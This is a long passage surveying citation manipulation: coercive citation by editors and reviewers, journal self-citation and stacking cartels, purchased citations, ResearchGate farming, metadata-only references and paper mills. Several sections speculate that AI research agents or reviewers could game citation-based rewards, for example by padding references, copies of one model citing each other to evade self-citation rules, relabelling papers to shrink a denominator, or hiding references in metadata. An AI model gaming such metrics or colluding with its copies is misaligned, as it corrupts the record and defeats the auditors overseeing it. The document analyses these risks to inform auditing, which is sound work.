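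The 2017 survey suggests that some authors pad their citations before anyone asks. More than 40% of respondents agreed that they would probably add unneeded citations before submitting to a journal known to ask for them. The odds of a more willing answer were 49% higher among those who knew about coercion, and a further 57% higher among those who had experienced it. Fong and Wilhite say they cannot tell which way the causation runs. But if knowing about coercion is enough to make authors add citations, an editor needs to coerce only a few authors for others to hear about it and do the same.

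When authors pad their reference lists with citations to a journal before submitting to it, the editor doesn't need to ask for them. The correspondence then contains no improper request, and comparing the submitted and published versions reveals no suspicious additions. Fong and Wilhite thought coercion would be easier to police than undeserved authorship because editors put their requests in writing, but padding in advance leaves no such record. The practice could even outlast the editor who caused it, since a successor who never asks for citations would still receive them for as long as the journal kept its reputation for expecting them. An auditor who counts only demands could therefore find fewer of them when the practice is most effective.

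### Reviewers who ask for themselves

Editors who coerce authors usually want citations to their journal, which raise its JIF, while reviewers are more likely to want citations to their own papers. *Cite-seeing and reviewing* reports an earlier survey of 220 researchers at an American environmental health institute, in which 22.7% said reviewers had asked them for unnecessary references to the reviewer's publications.

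Publishers can study this without relying on authors' memories, because they know who reviewed which paper. In *Citation manipulation* (2019), Fennell and Baas used records from Elsevier, their employer, to identify the 69,096 reviewers who had reviewed at least five papers and published at least five. Of these, 54,821 had received at least one citation from a paper they reviewed. Such citations are usually innocent, since editors look for reviewers who have worked on the same subject.

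Fennell and Baas then calculated what share of each reviewer's citations came from papers that the person had reviewed. The median was 1.1%. More than 1,000 reviewers had unusual citation patterns, and for these the researchers checked whether the citations had entered the papers during peer review. They sorted the reviewers as follows:

| Share of the reviewer's citations added during review | Label | Share of reviewers |
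|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | "Innocent" | 98.5% |
| 10% to 90% | "Medium suspicious" | 1.4% |
| Over 90% | "Highly suspicious" | 0.1% |

The two suspicious groups would total about 820 of the 54,821 reviewers, though the researchers admitted that their cut-offs were arbitrary. Editage's *Elsevier probes its peer reviewers for potential citation manipulation* gives a lower figure from a later paper by the same pair, who found that authors had consistently cited close to 500 reviewers.

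Reviewers who abuse their role are rare, but even one can collect many citations. Fennell and Baas describe a "Dr X" with an h-index of 90. Of 152 papers that Dr X had reviewed, 146 cited Dr X's work. They contained 1,427 references to it, more than nine per paper, which made up 14% of the citations to Dr X in the analysis. Dr X was "entirely unrepentant", and Dr X's institute did not respond to Elsevier.

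The method covers only Elsevier's journals, and it can miss a dishonest reviewer who has several profiles. Reviewers' reports were hard to analyze and sometimes inaccessible, so the method cannot rule out that an added citation was the author's idea or another reviewer's. Authors can also guess who will review their paper and cite that person in advance, and the method would then count the reviewer as innocent.

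Elsevier responded by removing manipulative reviewers and reminding the others that any citations they request must be relevant. It was also looking into ways to flag suspicious reviews before publication, according to *University teams with journal publisher to detect and prevent citation manipulation* (2019). *Coercive citation* (2023) drew on a survey of 205 editors in management and marketing and a check of 30 journal websites. It found that most of the journals did not discuss coercive requests by reviewers and had no obvious process to screen for them.

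The largest recent study, by Barnett, covers 37,332 reviews from four journals that publish every version of an article along with its signed reviews. About 6% of the reviews cited the reviewer's own work. Barnett compared reviewers who had read the same version of the same article, which rules out differences between articles as an explanation. Reviewers who cited themselves had 43% lower odds of approving a first version and 85% lower odds of approving a later one. However, reviewers who cited other people's work were about as reluctant to approve, so many of the requests for citations may have reflected real gaps.

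Stronger evidence of a trade comes from 441 cases in which the first version of an article did not cite the reviewer and the reviewer's report mentioned their own papers. Reviewers approved 92% of the second versions that cited them, compared with 76% of those that did not. Barnett concludes that some reviewers treat peer review as a transaction. However, this analysis was unplanned and did not match reviewers of the same article, so the difference may instead arise because authors who added the reference also followed the rest of the reviewer's advice and submitted a better revision.

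Publishing the reviews did not stop the practice, perhaps because hardly anyone reads them. In a sample of 200, the average review had 1.2 views a year. The journals' publisher, F1000, now checks reviews that contain three or more citations to the reviewer's own articles and can decline a review if the reviewer refuses to remove inappropriate citations.

### When AI systems review AI authors

Coercion depends on a gatekeeper who gains from the citation and an author for whom complying is cheap. An author who cares only about acceptance will comply when

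Δ*p* × *V* > *c*,

where Δ*p* is the increase in the chance of acceptance, *V* is the value of acceptance to the author, and *c* is the cost of adding the references. For a scientist, *c* includes the discomfort of doing something that most colleagues consider wrong. For a research agent whose reward depends on acceptance, *c* may be close to zero unless its developers penalise needless references. This is an inference from the incentives, and an agent's other training might make it refuse.

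At Agents4Science, a conference held in October 2025, AI systems were the primary authors, with humans as co-authors, and also reviewed the papers (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*). GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored the 253 complete submissions from 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 went on to a human expert, and the organisers accepted 48. The AI reviewers' scores therefore eliminated 174 papers before any human expert reviewed them.

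An automated checker flagged at least one possibly invented reference in about 56% of the submissions, which suggests that adding references took little effort. An invented reference credits nobody, but a system that produces one so easily could presumably add a real one on request.

The AI reviewers had no apparent reason to demand citations. The organisers had adjusted the models' instructions so that their scores would agree with human reviewers' scores on past papers, without using citation counts. Bianchi and colleagues report no coercive requests, though they do not describe looking for any. They did find two submissions containing attempts to manipulate the AI reviewers, and neither was accepted.

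Small changes to such a conference could give reviewers a motive to demand citations. Agents might review papers on a platform where they also earn reputation from citations, or a developer might keep whichever reviewer model brought a journal the most citations. Averaging several scores limits one reviewer's power to extract citations. A paper with scores of 4, 4 and 3 averages 3.67 and fails, so the third reviewer could demand citations in exchange for raising the score to 4, which would let the paper pass. The same reviewer could not rescue a paper with scores of 2, 2 and 3. This protection would be much weaker if all three reviewers were copies of one model or belonged to one owner. These scenarios are inferences, and Agents4Science did not test them.

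The motive for manipulating citations can also come from a human who uses AI. One review in Barnett's sample contained a stock chatbot phrase, which suggests the reviewer used AI to write it. The review included six citations to the reviewer's own papers without justification. It is unclear whether the model or the reviewer chose those references, but the reviewer received the credit.

Research on AI-written reviews has not yet measured coercive citation requests. *PRAIB* (Żurawicki, Farganus et al., 2026) compared human reviews of 1,000 machine-learning papers with 11,000 reviews by five language models. In the main comparison, the four general-purpose models gave no formally formatted citations to outside work. Human reviews averaged 0.11 such citations, and those by a model trained for reviewing averaged 0.19.

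These low figures may understate how often AI reviewers push citations, because the method would miss a request to "cite more recent work from this journal", which contains no formatted reference. Wilhite and Fong's definition covers such vague requests. The models also had no access to outside sources, so a reviewer with a search tool might cite much more.

An AI reviewer could encourage citation padding even if nobody gains from it. *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review* (2026) includes instructions for AI reviewers that imitate human reviewing habits and describe missing citations to important recent work as "a sign of poor scholarship". The standard is reasonable, but a model may find it easier to notice a short reference list than to judge whether a particular omission matters. A writing agent that learned during training to pad for such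 a reviewer would submit papers already padded, so an auditor would find no request for citations in the review logs.

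## How journals raise their impact factor

The JIF is a ratio, so an editor can raise it by adding citations to the numerator or by taking items out of the denominator. The journal in the earlier example had 100 citable items and 200 citations, for a JIF of 2.0. If a partner journal supplies 60 more citations to work from the JIF window, the JIF rises to 260 ÷ 100 = 2.6, and those 60 make up 60 ÷ 260 = 23% of the numerator. If Clarivate instead reclassifies 20 of the 100 items as not citable, the JIF rises to 200 ÷ 80 = 2.5 with no new citations.

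Reclassification raises the JIF only because citations to the reclassified items still count in the numerator. Suppose those 20 items had received 40 citations, an average share. If Clarivate removed these citations as well, the JIF would be 160 ÷ 80 = 2.0, the same as before.

Known ways to manipulate the JIF include publishing many non-citable articles and running editorials full of references to the journal's own recent papers (Chorus and Waltman, 2016, *A Large-Scale Analysis of Impact Factor Biased Journal Self-Citations*). An editorial that cites 30 such papers would lift the example journal from 2.0 to 2.3 without being counted in the denominator. But journals also print letters and editorials because readers want them, so printing many of them is not evidence of gaming.

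If a fraction *s* of the numerator comes from one source, the effect of that source on the JIF is

JIF with the source ÷ JIF without it = 1 ÷ (1 − *s*).

The partner journal above supplied 23% of the numerator, which multiplies the JIF by 1.3. A source that supplies half of the numerator doubles the JIF. The multiplier depends only on the source's share, so cases can be compared without knowing how many papers each journal published.

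### Self-citation aimed at the JIF window

Editors have the most influence over references in their own journals. An editor who is gaming the JIF should want self-citations only to papers in the JIF window. Chorus and Waltman built a measure on this idea. For a journal's papers from the last two years, they calculate the share of citations that come from the journal itself, then divide it by the same share for papers from the five years before that. If self-citations make up 30% of the citations to the recent papers and 15% of those to the older ones, the ratio is 2.

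Most journals have a ratio above 1, and there are honest reasons for this. A reader who wants to extend a recent paper may send the follow-up to the same journal. Authors may notice where the newest papers in their reference list appeared and submit there. New ideas also tend to spread first among a journal's regular readers. Heneberg (2016), in *From Excessive Journal Self-Cites to Citation Stacking*, likewise found that self-citations to 60 journals in three fields generally arrived sooner than citations from other journals.

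These legitimate reasons don't obviously explain the trend. From 1987 to about 2004, the average ratio stayed close to 1.4, and about 2% of journals had a ratio above 3. By 2015, the average was 1.68 and the share above 3 was 5.6%. The rise began a few years after interest in the JIF started to grow, and it was strongest in the life sciences, where journals published the most editorials about the JIF. Chorus and Waltman call this circumstantial evidence of increasing manipulation. Their data also grew from 2,686 journals in 2004 to 4,767 in 2015, so the added journals, if their practices differ, may explain some of the change.

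They also compared the ratio with Wilhite and Fong's survey of coercive citation. They could calculate it for 64 of the journals that at least two respondents had named as coercive. These journals averaged 1.93, compared with 1.54 for social science journals in general, and about a third of them had ratios in the top tenth for social science journals. But of the ten journals with the most accusations per published paper, two had ratios below the median. The ratio is therefore useful for deciding which journals to examine first, but a journal with a low ratio may still be coercing citations.

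Clarivate acts only on much more extreme cases. Its *Journals Suppressed from 2024 JCR Data (2025 release)* (2025) lists 16 journals that lost their impact factors because of self-citation. Self-citations made up between 49% and 92% of the citations counted in their impact factors. A 49% share nearly doubles a journal's impact factor, and a 92% share multiplies it by 12.5.

A very high share of self-citations can have an innocent explanation in a small field. In 2018 Clarivate suppressed the JIF of *Archives of Budo*, a martial arts journal whose self-citations made up 45% of its JIF numerator. A commenter on The Scholarly Kitchen (2018) defended the journal, arguing that self-citation was inevitable because no other martial arts journal had a JIF. Even if that explains the self-citations, it doesn't make the JIF a good basis for comparing the journal with others in sports science.

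### Citation stacking between journals

Self-citation is easy to spot because the references and the papers they cite are in the same journal. In citation stacking, a donor journal supplies the citations, so the recipient's reference lists look normal.

*The Emergence of a Citation Cartel* (2012), an article by the publishing consultant Phil Davis in The Scholarly Kitchen, describes what he later called the first known case. The JIF of the medical journal *Cell Transplantation* had risen from 3.482 in 2006 to 6.204 in 2010. Two other journals, *Medical Science Monitor* and *The Scientific World Journal*, had never cited it before 2010. That year, *Medical Science Monitor* published a review with 490 references, 445 of them to papers in *Cell Transplantation*. One such review, with all 445 references to papers in the JIF window, would raise the example journal's JIF from 2.0 to 6.45.

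The group consisted of four biomedical journals. Later in 2012, Thomson Reuters, which published the JIF before Clarivate, suspended the JIFs of three of them. Journals also retracted two of the papers involved, and Retraction Watch's *A first papers retracted for citation manipulation* (2012) linked the timing of the retractions to the exclusion of *The Scientific World Journal*.

Editors in Brazil had been running a similar scheme since 2009. Mauricio Rocha-e-Silva, then editor of *Clinics*, and several colleagues published articles with hundreds of references to papers in one another's journals. A reporter who had covered the case for *Nature* counted seven such reviews in 2011, all targeting papers from 2009 and 2010, in a comment on The Scholarly Kitchen. According to Retraction Watch, each article avoided citing its own journal, so checks for excessive self-citation missed the arrangement.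 Thomson Reuters exposed it in June 2013 with a program that looked for bursts of citations from one journal to another.

Thomson Reuters suspended the JIFs of four Brazilian journals, which Pesquisa FAPESP names as *Clinics*, *Jornal Brasileiro de Pneumologia*, *Revista da Associação Médica Brasileira* and *Acta Ortopédica Brasileira*. Rocha-e-Silva did not deny the scheme. According to Inside Higher Ed, he said, "We've been caught wrong-footed," and attributed the scheme to frustration with how a government agency evaluated graduate programmes. He lost his post as editor, and *Clinics* later retracted two more of the papers, as Retraction Watch's *Medical journal guilty of citation manipulation retracts two "inadequate" review articles* reports.

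Heneberg found a third network by looking at citations between journals of one publisher. The *Romanian Journal of Physics*, *Romanian Reports in Physics* and the *Proceedings of the Romanian Academy, Series A* had all multiplied their JIFs in a short time, though none had a high rate of self-citation. Together the three supplied between 55.9% and 64.7% of the citations that counted towards each journal's JIF. By the formula above, this made their JIFs between 2.3 and 2.8 times as high as they would have been without citations from the group. The three journals rarely cited papers in the group from outside the JIF window. Journals from one country and one publisher will share authors and topics, which could explain much of their mutual citation, but less easily why it drops so sharply outside the window.

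### When stacking is a cartel

The economist Georg Franck warned of citation cartels in 1999. The word "cartel" implies that the members have agreed to cite each other. Citation data can't show such an agreement, only that citations are concentrated among certain journals, so Thomson Reuters preferred the term "stacking". In the Brazilian case, one of the organisers admitted the agreement.

In 2016 Thomson Reuters suspended *Applied Clinical Informatics* for its part in distorting the citation record of another medical informatics journal, *Methods of Information in Medicine*. *Applied Clinical Informatics* had supplied 39% of the citations to *Methods* in 2015, and 86% of these were to papers from the previous two years. Davis traced many of the citations to four papers by two editors who both sat on the editorial boards of both journals. This case is harder to judge because the four papers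 analysed what the journals had recently published and listed every analysed paper as a reference.

The publisher called the stacking "an unintentional consequence" of efforts to study how theory and practice connect. It appealed and offered to leave the four papers out of the calculation, but Thomson Reuters refused. Davis did not dispute the stated intent, but he thought the referencing was odd. The editors could have described their dataset without citing each paper, chosen papers from outside the JIF window, or put the list in an appendix. The editors apologised and said they would use an appendix in future or stop publishing such papers.

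A single article may also get a journal flagged without any sign of a scheme. In 2018 Clarivate suppressed the JIFs of three journals on the history of economics because one of them, *History of Economic Ideas*, had supplied 56% of the citations in the second journal's numerator and 64% of those in the third's. Its editor, Nicola Giocoli, replied that the citations came from its annual survey of recent literature and that the other two journals were not responsible. The editors of those two journals appealed. One survey can produce shares this large in a small field. If a journal has 30 citations in its numerator, a survey with 40 references to its recent papers will supply 40 ÷ 70 = 57% of the new total.

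Davis later asked, also in The Scholarly Kitchen, whether suppression is biased against small fields. It could be, since the same survey would supply only 4% of the citations counted in the JIF of a journal that already had 1,000. There was a case for withholding the small journals' JIFs, because the survey distorted them whatever its purpose. But the editors also had a reasonable complaint that suppression makes innocent journals look guilty. One commenter suggested removing the survey and recalculating the JIFs, which would have addressed both concerns.

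### A citation ring among researchers

Researchers can also form groups that raise one another's citation counts. *Uncovering a “citation ring”* (Fisch, 2026) describes a Retraction Watch report about Thippa Reddy Gadekallu, a computer scientist at Zhejiang A&F University in China. Gadekallu had published more than 440 articles in ten years, including one every four days in 2023, and by 2025 they had more than 23,000 citations. Retraction Watch alleges that his network of more than 1,000 co-authors worked as a citation ring.

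The size of these numbers doesn't prove that anyone manipulated citations. María de los Ángeles Oviedo García of the University of Seville, who examined the editors' names that publishers print with articles, alleges that Gadekallu and his co-authors served as editors and reviewers, passed review assignments to each other, and insisted that authors cite the group's work. If she is right, the group used coercive citation to get citations from people outside it. Gadekallu told Retraction Watch that he understood why the pattern might look concerning, but said, "I categorically deny any behind the scenes coordination, pressure, or exchange regarding citations". Oviedo García wants the journals where the co-authors were editors to investigate.

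Large groups are hard to detect from the citations between any two members. Even if the co-authors had supplied all 23,000 citations, each would have supplied only about 23 on average. In the journal cases, by contrast, a single donor journal often supplied a third or more of the citations counted in the recipient's impact factor.

### Suppressions from 2013 to 2026

The number of suppressed journals has fluctuated without a steady trend. The record is 66 suppressed journals, 37 of them for the first time, as reported in *Journals Guilty of Citation Inflation* (Palmer, 2013). *Seventeen journals lose impact factors for suspected citation manipulation* (Retraction Watch, 2024) gives the totals for 2020 to 2022 and for 2024, and *Truly devastating* (Retraction Watch, 2023) covers the 2023 release. For 2026, Nandita Quaderi, the editor-in-chief of Clarivate's Web of Science, mentioned eight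 suppressed journals in an interview with Zhang (2026).

| Release | Journals suppressed | For self-citation | For stacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 66 | – | – |
| 2018 | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| 2020 | 33 | 33 | – |
| 2021 | 10 | – | – |
| 2022 | 3 | – | – |
| 2023 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2024 | 17 | 6 | 11 |
| 2025 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 2026 | 8 | – | – |

Pesquisa FAPESP attributes six of the 17 suppressions in 2024 to self-citation. That leaves 11 for stacking, the only other reason Clarivate gave.

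Clarivate very rarely suppresses a journal's JIF. Its 2025 release covered 22,249 journals (Clarivate, 2025), of which about one in 1,100 lost its JIF. The 2026 release covered 22,643 (Clarivate, *Advancing transparency and responsible journal evaluation*, 2026), of which eight lost theirs, or about one in 2,800.

These rates are a poor guide to how many journals manipulate their JIFs. Davis pointed out that the thresholds were so high that one journal escaped suppression after raising its JIF nearly fivefold and moving to first place in its category. Changes from year to year are also hard to interpret. Clarivate attributed the 2024 increase partly to the 7,200 journals it had just added. Coverage was slightly wider again in 2026, yet suppressions fell by more than half. Editors may have become more careful, or the drop may have been due to chance, since the totals are small.

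A suppressed journal stays in the Web of Science and can get a JIF again once the unusual pattern has gone. Clarivate says suppression is not a punishment, but Retraction Watch (2025) notes it can hurt a journal and the people who publish there. Editors will probably change their behaviour to avoid it.

### Did sanctions push journals towards stacking?

A rule against one kind of gaming may lead people to switch to another. The title of Heneberg's paper suggests that journals switched from excessive self-citation to citation stacking. Such a switch would matter to anyone who plans to penalise self-citation by AI agents.

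Heneberg's data show that journals can raise their JIF by stacking instead of self-citation. The three Romanian journals multiplied their JIFs while keeping self-citation low or moderate, so a check on self-citation alone would not have flagged them. The Brazilian scheme evaded such checks for the same reason.

The data do not show that sanctions caused a switch. Heneberg did not track the same journals before and after a sanction, and the Romanian journals may never have relied on self-citation. Editors might also choose stacking because colleagues at other journals are willing to help, whether or not anyone monitors self-citation.

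Journals did not generally retreat from self-citation aimed at the JIF window after the well-publicised suspensions of 2012 and 2013. The share of journals with a Chorus and Waltman ratio above 3 dipped from 5.2% in 2012 to 4.8% in 2013, but by 2015 it had reached 5.6%, the highest value in their data. Some journals may have switched away from self-citation while others took it up, which would not be visible in the overall share.

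The suppression record doesn't show a lasting shift either. Stacking accounted for most cases in 2023 and 2024, but self-citation accounted for 16 of the 20 in 2025. Stacking also has no good baseline, because Thomson Reuters only revealed its program for detecting it in 2013. An increase in recorded cases after that date could be due to new detection efforts rather than more stacking.

There is some evidence that sanctions change the behaviour of the journals that receive them. Davis reported that self-citation drops drastically when suppressed journals return to the rankings. To test whether these journals switch to stacking, in which partner journals supply the citations, a study would have to measure citations from partners at the same point and compare them with those of similar journals that Clarivate had not suppressed. The case for a switch would be much stronger if citations from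 partners rose as self-citations fell. For now, the evidence shows only that a rule against self-citation leaves stacking available, and that some editors have used it.

### Agents that may not cite themselves

A developer who stops counting an agent's self-citations has to decide what counts as the same agent. If the rule covers only papers published under one agent's name, copies of the agent can cite each other freely. Suppose ten copies have each published one paper, and each then writes a second paper that cites the first papers of the other nine. Every first paper gains nine citations, none of which the rule counts as a self-citation, and no copy has cited another more than once.

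Copies of one AI model could end up citing each other without exchanging a message, because they have the same habits. For example, a model that prefers papers written in its own style would tend to favour the work of its copies. This would take less effort than the Brazilian scheme, in which several editors had to reach an agreement and trust one another to keep it.

Whether training would reinforce this habit depends on how the developer calculates the reward. A citation raises only the cited copy's score. If the developer rewards all ten copies for their combined citations, training reinforces the habit. If the developer rewards each copy only for beating the group's average, the nine extra citations each copy receives cancel out. A few copies that cite only each other would still beat the average, as would two agents from different owners that trade citations. None of this applies to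 an agent whose reward comes from a model trained on past citations.

Dogah's rule for agents with the same owner would cover copies of an agent but not citation trades between agents with different owners. The journal record is therefore a reason for auditors to check for such trades as soon as a pipeline penalises self-citation, even if nobody has yet seen agents switch from self-citation to trading.

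An agent could also raise its score by shrinking a denominator. If a developer scores agents by citations per paper, an agent with ten papers and 40 citations scores 4. If it relabels its two uncited papers as technical notes that don't count, it scores 5. A developer can prevent this by having someone other than the agent decide, before the citations arrive, what counts as a paper.

### Raising the acceptance rate with hopeless papers

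Journals gain from a smaller denominator, but authors who submit to a conference could gain from a larger one. Shan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this denominator gaming. They argue that AI conferences try to accept about the same fraction of submissions every year. Someone could therefore use AI agents to submit many papers that have no chance of acceptance, and the conference would accept more of the genuine papers to keep its rate stable.

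Let *a* be the usual acceptance rate, *N*h the number of genuine submissions and *N*a the number of hopeless ones. The conference accepts *a* × (*N*h + *N*a) papers. If all of them are genuine, the acceptance rate for genuine papers is

*a* × (1 + *N*a/*N*h).

A conference that accepts 25% of submissions will accept 250 of 1,000 genuine papers. If it also receives 200 hopeless papers, it will accept 25% of 1,200, or 300. All 300 will be genuine papers, so the acceptance rate for genuine papers will rise to 30% even though none of them has improved.

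The argument depends on the acceptance rate staying fixed. Shan and colleagues support this assumption with figures for 2021 to 2025. At NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, the rate averaged 25.5% with a standard deviation of 0.53 percentage points. The standard deviation was higher at ICML, another machine-learning conference (2.84 points), and at AAAI, which covers AI more broadly (3.20 points). A five-point rise for genuine papers would be large compared with any of these deviations, but the rates at ICML and AAAI varied too much to be evidence that organisers hold closely to a target.

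Even a perfectly stable acceptance rate would not show whether organisers aim for that rate or accept every paper above a fixed standard. Under a fixed standard, if submissions double and the mix of good and bad papers stays the same, the number accepted also doubles and the rate doesn't change. The two policies would give different results only when hopeless papers arrived. Organisers with a fixed standard would still accept 250 papers, so the overall rate would fall to 250 ÷ 1,200 = 20.8% and genuine authors would gain nothing.

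Organisers might also add only half of the 50 extra places, in which case the rate for genuine papers would be 27.5%. The formula also assumes that reviewers reject every hopeless paper. If they accepted 10% of the 200, those 20 papers would take places from genuine ones, and the rate for genuine papers would be 28%.

Whoever ran the scheme would share the benefit with every other author. An author with ten papers of ordinary quality could expect 2.5 acceptances at 25% and 3 at 30%, so the 200 hopeless papers would bring that author half an extra acceptance on average, and other authors would get the remaining 49.5 places. The scheme would help someone whose papers fall just below the usual cut-off much more, since all of them might get in, but authors can rarely know this in advance. A larger conference would also require more hopeless papers. NeurIPS received more than 30,000 submissions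 in 2025, so raising the rate from 25% to 30% would have required about 6,000.

Shan and colleagues suggest that conferences announce a range for the number of papers they will accept, regardless of how many are submitted. Hopeless papers would then not affect the number of places, but a conference might have to reject good work in a strong year. A fixed quality standard would avoid that problem, but reviewers would have to apply it consistently from year to year.

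The same weakness can arise in an automated research pipeline. If a developer keeps the best quarter of each agent's ideas, an agent that proposes 20 serious ideas gets five through. If it adds 20 worthless ones, it gets ten through, and the extra five may be serious ideas that would otherwise have been rejected. Keeping a fixed number of ideas, or judging each against a fixed standard, removes the gain from adding worthless ones.

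## How citations are manufactured and sold

Coercion and citation stacking require an editor or reviewer who can influence what a journal publishes, but people who produce the citing papers themselves can fill the reference lists however they like. Researchers have documented several operations that make citations in bulk, some of which sell them. Careless use of AI has also begun to add false or unearned citations to the literature.

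### Citations for sale

Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024) bought 50 citations for a scientist they had invented and described the purchase in *Google Scholar is manipulatable*. *Scientific Reports* published the study the following year as *Citation manipulation through citation mills and pre-print servers*. The team first sent a survey to more than 30,000 academics at the world's ten highest-ranked universities to learn whether such citations would be worth having. Most respondents said they consider citation counts when evaluating candidates. Of those, over 60% get the counts from Google Scholar, which indexes papers it finds online with almost no vetting.

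The researchers then collected 1.6 million Google Scholar profiles and looked closely at five with highly irregular patterns. On average, 96% of these authors' citations in their peak year were missing from Scopus, compared with 43% for comparable authors. Scopus is limited to journals that an independent board has selected. One scientist had received 2,025 citations in a single year from 45 papers that each cited that person 45 times. In another case, a three-page paper had more than 200 references, 167 of them to one scientist who had not written the paper, so a check for self-citation would have missed them.

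The researchers found a seller through an account on ResearchGate, a site where scientists share papers. The account hosted many of the papers that cited one of the five authors, and it linked to a website advertising an "H-index & Citations Booster". The researchers contacted the seller as their invented scientist and within weeks had their 50 citations, spread over five papers. Four of these papers discussed the politics of fake news but appeared consecutively in a special issue of a journal that mainly publishes chemistry. In two of the five, the main text mentioned none of the works in the reference list. The papers also cited other authors in bulk, which suggests that the seller fills several orders with one reference list.

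A single purchase proves that citations are for sale, but not that many scientists buy them. Ibrahim and colleagues could not tell whether the five suspicious authors had paid, since citation data doesn't record payments. Some of the other evidence was disappearing, as 32% of the articles that cited the five authors were no longer on their original servers, though Google Scholar still counted their citations.

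Some brokers arrange exchanges instead of sales. An informant's account in For Better Science's *The citation payola* (2025) describes agents who run pools of papers for several groups of authors. An author cites papers from the pool, which may share little more with the author's own work than a label such as "materials science". The agent then asks other groups to cite that author, and may promise a number in advance, such as 30 citations over the next year. Members of a pool need to trust only the agent. The account can't establish how common these pools are.

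### Farming on ResearchGate

The investigation in *Citation Farming on ResearchGate* (Erdoğan, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) began when one of the researchers found an article on Google Scholar that falsely named them as an author. The topic matched the researcher's expertise, but the text was nonsense and the supposed co-authors did not exist at the institutions listed. A web search led to a ResearchGate account whose named owner had hundreds of papers but no trace outside the site. The team then found four similar accounts.

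The five accounts had uploaded 2,988 papers, many of them apparently written by language models. The researchers think about 1,000 were meant to boost citations and the rest to make the accounts look credible. The accounts also seem to have re-uploaded some genuine older papers to claim co-authorship.

The 2,988 papers included 240 groups in which papers by different authors had identical reference lists. That is about 8 groups per 100 papers, compared with fewer than 1 per 100 in a collection of almost 35,000 physics papers. But the researchers' software captured only about a quarter of the references, so some of these lists may differ in the references it missed. It probably missed other planted citations too.

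A few authors got a large share of their citations from these groups. One had 436 citations on ResearchGate, of which 224 (51%) came from the groups. Another had only 27, of which 22 (81%) came from them. A well-known author listed by chance would have a much smaller share. But Erdoğan and colleagues warn that appearing in the lists does not prove involvement, because the operators may add unrelated authors to make the lists look natural.

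A recipient of planted citations could even be the target of an attack. The Scientist's *Fake authors, real citations* covers another network of preprints, in which invented authors cited real researchers. Liebel, one of the investigators, pointed out that somebody could automate the process to discredit a colleague with fake citations. Auditors who automatically punished recipients of planted citations would make such attacks worthwhile.

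### References that exist only in metadata

Several citation databases take their reference lists from metadata, the machine-readable records that publishers file with a registry called Crossref. A sneaked reference appears in a paper's metadata but not in the paper. Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of metadata manipulations*, found 80,205 sneaked references in 2,782 records from the *International Journal of Innovative Science and Research Technology*. All of them cited that same journal.

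The case came to light in July 2024, when Cristian Consonni alerted some of the researchers to one of the journal's articles. An automated screen had flagged it for strange paraphrases, and it had 237 citations three months after publication. The researchers searched the text of the citing papers for references to the article and could not find them.

The first records to contain sneaked references, filed in March 2024, had one each. By October, some had 71. Most of the papers that benefited gained one citation, but one gained 6,059. That is more than twice the number of affected records, so some records must have listed it more than once. The databases OpenAlex and Dimensions showed about 1,800 and 1,700 citations for it, perhaps because they count each citing paper only once.

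Publishers file these records, and Besançon and colleagues see no reason to think that the most-cited paper's authors were responsible. The journal benefited from its own publisher's records, which looks suspicious, but the researchers found no definitive evidence of manipulation rather than a malfunction. They describe a defunct dentistry journal where a malfunction seems to have produced a similar pattern. The journal apparently sent Crossref the same list of 155 references for every article, replacing only as many entries at the top as the article had references. The leftover entries repeatedly credited the same works, most probably by mistake.

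A research agent could add credit in the same way if it submitted its reference list as structured data, separately from the paper. A reviewer who read only the paper would not see the added references.

### Paper mills in cancer research

Paper mills are businesses that produce and sell low-quality or fraudulent papers. Richardson and colleagues (2025) describe how some mills act as brokers in a wider network of editors and authors who cooperate to get such papers published. Adrian Barnett and colleagues have since studied whether mills also supply citations. They posted a preprint in May 2026 and published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in October.

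The team examined 33,159 papers published between 2012 and 2023 in 20 high-impact molecular oncology journals. They used a classifier from their earlier work, based on the language model BERT, to score how closely each paper resembled retracted paper-mill papers. It flagged 4,085 papers, or 12.3%, as Xu Yue (2026) reported in China Science Daily. Only *Nature Cancer* had no flagged papers.

Flagged papers received up to twice as many citations as the others. The gap was widest in the first few years after publication, when citations can count towards a JIF, and then narrowed. According to Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026), the flagged papers nevertheless had fewer readers, and most of their citations came from other flagged papers. Barnett believes that mills cite their earlier papers so that a customer who buys a paper also gets citations.

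The researchers also calculated a two-year citation rate, similar to the JIF, for each journal. They estimated that papers from paper mills may have inflated the rate of the *Journal of Experimental & Clinical Cancer Research* by 10% to 21% a year. Flagged papers supplied 57% of the citations to that journal and to *Molecular Cancer*, but this share doesn't measure inflation, because a flagged paper can cite another paper for good reasons. BMC, which publishes both journals, is reviewing the findings and declined to comment on whether suspicious papers had inflated the journals' impact factors.

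Adam Day, founder of the research-data company Clear Skies, noted that earlier work had found the classifier wrongly flagging genuine papers. Barnett accepted that some of the 4,085 papers may be genuine, but replied that this would not change the overall trends in such a large sample.

Barnett's reply is incomplete, because a large sample reduces random error but does nothing about a classifier that makes the same kind of mistake repeatedly. In testing, the classifier had an accuracy of 0.91, according to the Institut national du cancer (2026). Suppose this means that it catches 91% of paper-mill products and wrongly flags 9% of genuine papers. If a fraction *p* of the papers come from mills, the share it flags is

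0.91 × *p* + 0.09 × (1 − *p*).

This equals 12.3% when *p* is about 4%. In that case, about 70% of the flagged papers would be genuine.

The error rate on genuine papers is probably much lower than 9%. When the team applied the classifier to 2.6 million cancer papers, it flagged only around 1% of those from the early 2000s, according to QUT (2026), Barnett's university, so it wrongly flagged at most around 1% of them. At that rate, it would wrongly flag at most about 330 of the 33,159 oncology papers, or 8% of the 4,085.

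The flags also have some independent support. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* reports that the classifier flagged many papers in which other researchers had found incorrect nucleotide sequences or cell lines, although it had no access to those findings. But genuine papers from the 2010s may resemble paper-mill products more than older papers do, especially in fields that mills imitate, so the share of false positives could be well above 8%.

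How these errors affect the citation gap depends on which genuine papers the classifier flags. If it flags them at random, the errors make the two groups more alike, and the true gap is larger than the measured one. If it tends to flag papers on fashionable topics, which attract more citations, the errors could create a gap that has nothing to do with mills. This second explanation is less likely because the flagged papers had few readers, and fashionable topics should attract readers as well as citations. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that mills inflate citations, but a flag is weak evidence that any particular paper came from a mill.

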